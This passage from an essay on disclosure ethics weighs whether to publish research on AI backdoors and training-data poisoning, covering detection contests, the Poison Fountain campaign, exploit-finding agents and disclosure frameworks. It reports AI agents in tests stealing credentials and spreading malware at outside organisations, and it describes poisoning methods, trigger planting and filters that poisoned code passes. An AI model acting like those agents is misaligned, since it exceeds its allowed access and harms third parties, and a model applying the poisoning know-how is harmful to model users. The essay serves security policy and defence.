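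Defences have had mixed results against backdoors made by strangers. In the Anti-BAD contest, each model had been backdoored with a different, undisclosed method, and six of the nine teams still beat the averaging method on models they hadn't seen. Detection has done worse. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) describes a study of more than 30,000 models in which existing detectors that need no clean data failed on most of the pre-trained ones, although their inventors had reported strong results. Nasr and colleagues found similar failures in defences against jailbreaks, but they used attacks designed to beat those defences, while these detectors failed on common attacks.

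In TrojAI, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because different teams make different mistakes. The advantage was less consistent on models that the testers had held back. To use this finding, a company would need detectors from people who don't share its methods, and it can get them most easily if they are published.

### Planted backdoors and missing comparisons

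Most of these exercises probably made the search easier than it would be in practice. Entrants nearly always knew there was something to find, and often knew how long the trigger was or what it did. Organisers also choose backdoors that work well, to make the contest fair. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of their training data to make the triggers strong, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only a tiny fraction of 1%. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports recovering planted triggers under realistic conditions, but says the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising its situation, not on particular words.

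Detection can also be harder in an exercise than in real life. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models specifically to fool the blue team, and the researchers point out that accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. A criminal with a few poisoned web pages has much less control over the result than that red team had. Nobody can say whether exercises are harder or easier overall without a collection of real backdoors to compare with the planted ones.

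The exercises also provide little evidence that collaboration itself improves security. In most of them, the red team handed over the models and the blue team searched alone, which tested the search but not the exchange of findings. Anthropic and the government testers did exchange findings, but no similar company tried to fix the same classifiers without help. Anthropic's own staff or a public bounty might have found the same weaknesses.

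A better experiment would give several blue teams the same models and the same number of hours. Half the teams would hear from the red team after each round and half would work alone, and all would then face new backdoors planted by someone else. This would need a lot of people. In Taylor and colleagues' game, one blue team had 280 person-hours to examine ten models, including a practice round, and the researchers say even that was too little to estimate how often the methods work.

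## What real-world harm would change the answer

The case for publishing attacks has always depended on who could get hurt. Carlini published attacks freely in 2018 but grew more careful as machine-learning models came into wide use. In February 2025 he described developments that might make him more cautious still, and by late 2026 some of them had partly happened. But those involved AI systems that break into computers, and there was still very little evidence that anyone had used a backdoor to do harm.

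### What Carlini said would change his mind

In an interview with Carlini, the host of Cognitive Revolution asked whether it was wise to teach language models to find attacks automatically, as Carlini was trying to do. The host was worried about something like a laboratory leak. Carlini mentioned the Morris worm, a program that took down much of the internet in the 1980s and may have escaped while its author was experimenting with it. He couldn't think of a similar accident since, partly, he thought, because researchers stop once they have demonstrated an attack. He said that spending a year building an agent specifically for attacks might go too far, much like spending a year designing malware.

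He then said an autonomous agent able to "magically break into any system" could change his view. He thought this unlikely, but was "open to changing my mind" if models improved quickly over the next year or two. On open-weight models, he said he probably wouldn't give everyone a "magic box" that could break into any government's systems, but he wasn't sure, because the owner of such a box could run it on their own systems and fix whatever it found. He also admitted he couldn't say in advance what evidence would turn him against open models.

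Carlini was talking about automated attack tools and powerful open models, not papers on backdoors. The tools were also still poor. In his experiments, models could often break a defence after he rewrote its core in about 20 lines of tidy code, but they failed completely on the researchers' original code.

### The agents of 2026

About a year later, the models could handle real code. Carlini had moved to Anthropic by then. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) mentions a conference talk in which he showed Claude Opus 4.6 finding and exploiting flaws in popular open-source projects. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* describes a presentation he gave in March on flaws in Ghost, a web-publishing program, and the Linux operating system. He had never found a bug in either before. He told the audience the models were now better at this work than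 he was. Two days later he wrote to his colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet," referring to Anthropic's next model.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but limited access to a group that included operators of critical infrastructure, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026). This resembles the defensive use of Carlini's magic box, because defenders could look for flaws before most attackers had the tool.

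By October, an unreleased Claude model had built five attack chains, in which each flaw opens the way to the next. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) lists the targets as Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that the Chrome work alone led to 62 entries in the public register of software flaws. Google, Apple and Microsoft fixed the flaws in their own products.

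This still falls short of breaking into any system. The Android attack required someone to have the victim's phone, and the Windows attack crashed the machine without taking it over. Anthropic also chose which successes to describe. But an agent that can attack the browsers and operating systems most people use is close enough to Carlini's condition to take seriously.

AI agents also broke into real organisations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, describe tests in which Claude mistakenly had internet access. Claude stole credentials and internal data from one outside organisation and spread malicious software that stole credentials from another. The break-ins began in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it audited its tests because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September,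 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had used Claude to get into OpenAI.

Carlini has responded by reconsidering who should get a powerful tool, and when. In June the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Anthropic complied by shutting off access for everyone. Carlini went to Washington with a team that argued releasing Fable was better than withholding it. His March note is probably the better guide to his own opinion, because it went against his employer's commercial interest, while the June argument supported it. He did not, in either case, call on researchers to stop publishing attacks.

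Better agents could make some backdoor papers more dangerous by doing the skilled work of building the attack. They could also help an attacker who wants to alter a model's stored weights break into the system that stores them. If agents make the break-in easy, the harder part will be altering the weights without anyone noticing, and a paper that explains how to do that will be more useful to the attacker.

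### Poison Fountain

Only one real campaign has a reported link to the 250-document study. Poison Fountain, which became widely known in January 2026, urges website owners to feed faulty data to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Futurism quotes its website as saying that AI threatens the human species and that the campaign wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs.

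SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says the Poison Fountain campaign was inspired by research on poisoning models with small amounts of data. Red Hot Cyber identifies this as Anthropic's October 2025 research and says the campaigners took it as confirmation that modern AI is easy to subvert. Both outlets, like Futurism, rely on The Register, so they don't independently confirm the link.

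Even if the link is real, the study seems to have given the campaigners encouragement but very little technical help. Souly and colleagues' documents all linked the same trigger to gibberish, which is why a few hundred were enough. Poison Fountain's documents contain many unrelated mistakes and have no common trigger, so they don't reinforce one another in the same way, and the study gives no reason to expect that 250 of them would noticeably damage a model. The campaigners also didn't need the code and data that Souly and colleagues withheld, because their poison was of a different kind.

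In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 322 documents from the Poison Fountain campaign by hand and found at least one defect in 68%, so nearly a third were harmless. To see how far the poison had spread, they searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text. Its crawls from January to June 2026 contained 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own feed. The archive had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site they checked.

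Ordinary filters would not reliably remove the poison. Zhang and colleagues ran the campaign's code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a coding model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check the code's form, not whether it does what it should. But StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories, not web pages, so someone would have to upload the poison there first. A tool called Slopinator automates this. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the campaign's text passed, depending on the filter.

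Nobody has shown that the campaign changed a model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train one on the data, and AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so those companies may have gathered far more than 14 documents or thrown all of them away. Because the campaign's effect is unknown, it is a poor basis for calling the 250-document study either harmless or harmful.

### Cases outside the laboratory

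Separating demonstrations, attempts and actual harm makes other cases easier to compare. It also matters whether a model learned the bad behaviour in training or repeated a web page it had just looked up.

| Case | What happened | Kind of case | Did a model learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril Security's altered model | A company uploaded a model that stated one chosen falsehood | Demonstration | Yes, the company changed its weights |
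| The hot-dog page | Chatbots repeated a journalist's invented ranking | Demonstration | Probably not |
| Poison Fountain | 14 documents reached a public web archive | Attempt | Unknown |
| Nepenthes | One page of generated nonsense reached a public training dataset | Attempt to waste crawlers' time | Unknown |
| False posts on Reddit | DuckDuckGo's AI announced that Donald Trump had died of rabies | Minor actual harm | Apparently not |

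A journalist published a web page ranking himself first among technology reporters at competitive hot-dog eating. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim, according to his account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. That is too fast for ordinary training, so despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search. A backdoor detector wouldn't help with this problem, which calls for better handling of search results.

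The same is probably true of the rabies story. Members of a Reddit group had posted false claims to mislead AI models, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) blames both this campaign and the AI's poor handling of its sources. The public saw a false answer, so the campaign did more than demonstrate a weakness. But anyone could check the claim in seconds, and no trigger was involved.

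Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues found one of these pages in FineWeb, a public training dataset, after searching more than 443 million documents. This shows that unwanted text can get through both collection and filtering, although one page of nonsense is unlikely to matter.

An attacker could also poison training data through other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a test of whether text in public comment sections could reach training data. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled and concluded that this kind of poisoning was feasible. Some kinds of poison didn't survive when a model rewrote the text to make synthetic training data, and advertisements weren't a workable route. Like Paxton-Fear's backdoor, this was a demonstration.

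A model file can also cause harm unrelated to what the model learned. An attacker can pack an ordinary malicious program into the file, which then runs when somebody loads it. The victim's losses may be just as serious, and such cases are a reason to scan downloads. But the attacker doesn't need a paper on training backdoors, so these cases shouldn't count as evidence that backdoor research has helped criminals.

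As of late November 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of someone planting a backdoor in a model's learned behaviour and using it to hurt people. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because victims may not recognise one. If investigators had a one-in-ten chance of identifying and publicising each attack, there would still be a 35% chance that the public had heard of none after ten attacks.

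Ordinary break-ins can also go unnoticed. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found the break-ins by its agents because it started looking for them. Hardly any deployers look for backdoors.

### When a paper deserves the blame

Suppose a backdoored coding assistant leaks customer records from several banks, and investigators find a paper that describes the method. To conclude that publishing the paper was a mistake, they would also need to show that the attackers used it, that the attackers were unlikely to find the method otherwise, and that defenders gained too little from the paper to make up for the harm.

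Investigators could show most convincingly that an attacker used published research by matching the attack to something the researchers released, such as a distinctive trigger or a set of poisoned examples. A mention in a manifesto is weaker evidence, because activists may cite a study that supports what they already planned to do. Some attacks would leave nothing to match. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so Zhang and colleagues had to trace it through crawl records instead of looking for known documents.

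It's hard to establish what the attackers would have done without the paper. Suppose, for illustration, that banks lost $10 million to attackers using its method, and there was a 70% chance that the attackers would have found the method by then anyway. The paper would account for about $3 million of the expected loss. If it also prevented $4 million of losses elsewhere, publishing it did more good than harm, though counting only the victims' losses would suggest otherwise. The prevented losses would be especially hard to estimate, because attacks that never happen aren't reported.

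Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) point out in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that attackers who already know about a flaw may become more comfortable using it once it is public. An attacker with a secret method has a reason to use it sparingly, since each attack could reveal it, and publication removes that reason. A paper could therefore lead even people who learned nothing from it to attack more often.

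Even if Poison Fountain had damaged a model, it would be a weak case against publishing the 250-document study. Zhang and colleagues date the release of NightShade, which artists use to corrupt image training data, to January 2024, and that of Nepenthes to January 2025. Both came out before the study, so people were already interfering with AI training and had tools to do it. The study may have made the campaign's organizers more confident or led them to start sooner, but it is unlikely to be the only reason the campaign exists.

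Kohno and colleagues also distinguish judging a decision by what happened from judging it by what was likely at the time. The two judgments can differ because luck affects whether a decision to publish, careful or careless, leads to harm. Investigators need to know the outcome to work out what caused the harm. But what a researcher could have known at the time is a fairer basis for deciding whether she acted badly, or what the next researcher should do.

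### When harm is a reason to publish sooner

A real-world attack can strengthen the case for disclosure. If criminals already use a method, secrecy mainly prevents their victims from learning about it. The banks in the example need to know quickly which model is affected, what the hidden behaviour looks like, and how to switch the model off. They don't need the code that planted the backdoor.

Private warnings can also go unanswered. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, November 2026) describes flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. The security firm Alt Security said fixes were available for the five flaws it had publicly identified, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had none. Publicity may have sped up the fixes, or the firm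 may have publicised those flaws because fixes were ready. Either way, the backlog is another reason to set a publication date in advance.

Restricting tools can hurt defenders too. Gallagher and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to investigate and repair the damage because it couldn't rely on an American one. If only a few large developers had access to a backdoor detector, a small deployer could end up in a similar position.

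### Conditions that would shift the balance

Five developments would make a more cautious approach easier to defend, but they don't all support the same precaution.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Response it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use published backdoor research | Code or poisoned data from a real attack matches a release | Leave code and data out of similar papers, but warn people about the attack at once |
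| The harm is severe | People die, or suffer losses that nobody can reverse | Share the method privately with the few people who can act |
| Those affected have no exit | Patients or job applicants can't avoid the model | Delay publication and first warn whoever chose the model |
| Nobody has a fix | Repairs keep failing against new versions of the attack | Publish a warning without the method if people can stop using the model, and consider silence if they can't |
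| Automation is cheap | An agent can rebuild the attack from the paper alone | Delay the method as well as the code |

The severity of a potential harm alone is a poor reason to withhold research, because it also makes a warning more valuable. Severity mainly affects how much risk of a leak or misuse a researcher should accept. A backdoor that makes comments rhyme probably doesn't need a disclosure plan, while one that changes drug doses may justify months of private work even if an attack is unlikely.

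Withholding the code for an attack is less useful when AI agents can rebuild it cheaply, and agents can already work from very little information. Anthropic describes how Claude found a flaw in GhostScript, a program that processes documents, by reading the public history of changes to its code. Claude found an earlier security fix and looked for other places where the programmers had left the same mistake. If a short record of a repair can lead an agent to a new flaw, a detailed paper could easily give it enough to rebuild an attack.

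Researchers could test this before they publish by giving an agent the draft without the code, on a machine with no internet access, and seeing how long it takes to produce a working backdoor. If the agent succeeds in an afternoon, they have to decide whether to release the method at all. If it still hasn't succeeded after a week, leaving out the code is probably worthwhile. They should repeat the test when better models come out, and ideally check whether the agent can devise the attack without the paper.

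Whether private sharing protects users depends on the recipient. In the simplest of Kohno and colleagues' disclosure scenarios, judging by consequences or by rights leads to telling the manufacturer first. They then imagine a manufacturer that would sue to block publication and wouldn't write a patch. Telling that company first leaves its users worst off, because they get neither a warning nor a repair. A researcher who suspects a manufacturer would respond this way could go to a regulator or a coordination centre instead.

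Staying silent about a weakness is justified only if the harm would be serious, nobody can fix the weakness, the people at risk can't leave, and attackers probably don't know about it. The enrolment flaw Carlini found at Berkeley nearly met these conditions, but the university could in principle have fixed it. A researcher who stays silent should reconsider regularly, because evidence that attackers had found the weakness would remove the main reason for keeping quiet.

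A researcher can also disclose that a weakness exists without describing it. In his 2024 essay, Carlini said he had left a moderately serious flaw in Malaysia's immigration system unreported for a few months because he couldn't find out how to contact the government, and he asked readers for help. This revealed that the flaw existed but gave attackers very little information they could use to exploit it.

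### Judging by consequences and judging by rights

People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about disclosure. Kohno and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical security flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can update the device, but patients still use it and new patients still receive it. In their scenario, nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and other engineers would learn nothing from it. Telling a large enough group of doctors would eventually make the flaw public, so the choice is between full disclosure and silence.

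The device adds ten years to a patient's life. If patients hear about the flaw, some will refuse the device or have it removed, and others will keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never happen. Judged by its consequences, disclosure does only harm, so the right choice is to say nothing.

On a rights-based view, the answer is to disclose, because patients are entitled to make an informed decision about a device in their own bodies, even if most of them might prefer not to know. Kohno and colleagues don't say which answer is right. They want researchers and conference reviewers to notice when an ethical disagreement is of this kind, because more evidence about attackers won't settle it.

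A similar backdoor case might involve a hospital that uses a model to spot tumours on scans. The developer has closed, no replacement is as good, and a researcher finds a backdoor that makes the model miss a tumour when a rare mark appears on the image. Suppose publicity would lead 50 patients to refuse the scan, and two of them would die of cancers the scan would have found. If the chance of anyone using the backdoor is close to zero, silence is better when judged by consequences. If an attack is likely to kill ten people and a warning would prevent it, disclosure is better on both views.

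Real cases are less clear-cut than either example. When an attack is possible, the rights view is also harder to apply, because disclosure might lead to attacks on patients, who have a right not to be harmed. Kohno and colleagues also point out that real researchers have more than two options, and could let a regulator make or share the decision and work with doctors on a message that doesn't frighten people unnecessarily.

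The two views differ more on warnings than on technical details. A patient deciding whether to have the scan needs to know that the model has a hidden fault, how likely the fault is to matter, and what the alternatives are. She doesn't need to know which mark triggers it, so a researcher who believes patients have a right to the warning could still keep the trigger secret.
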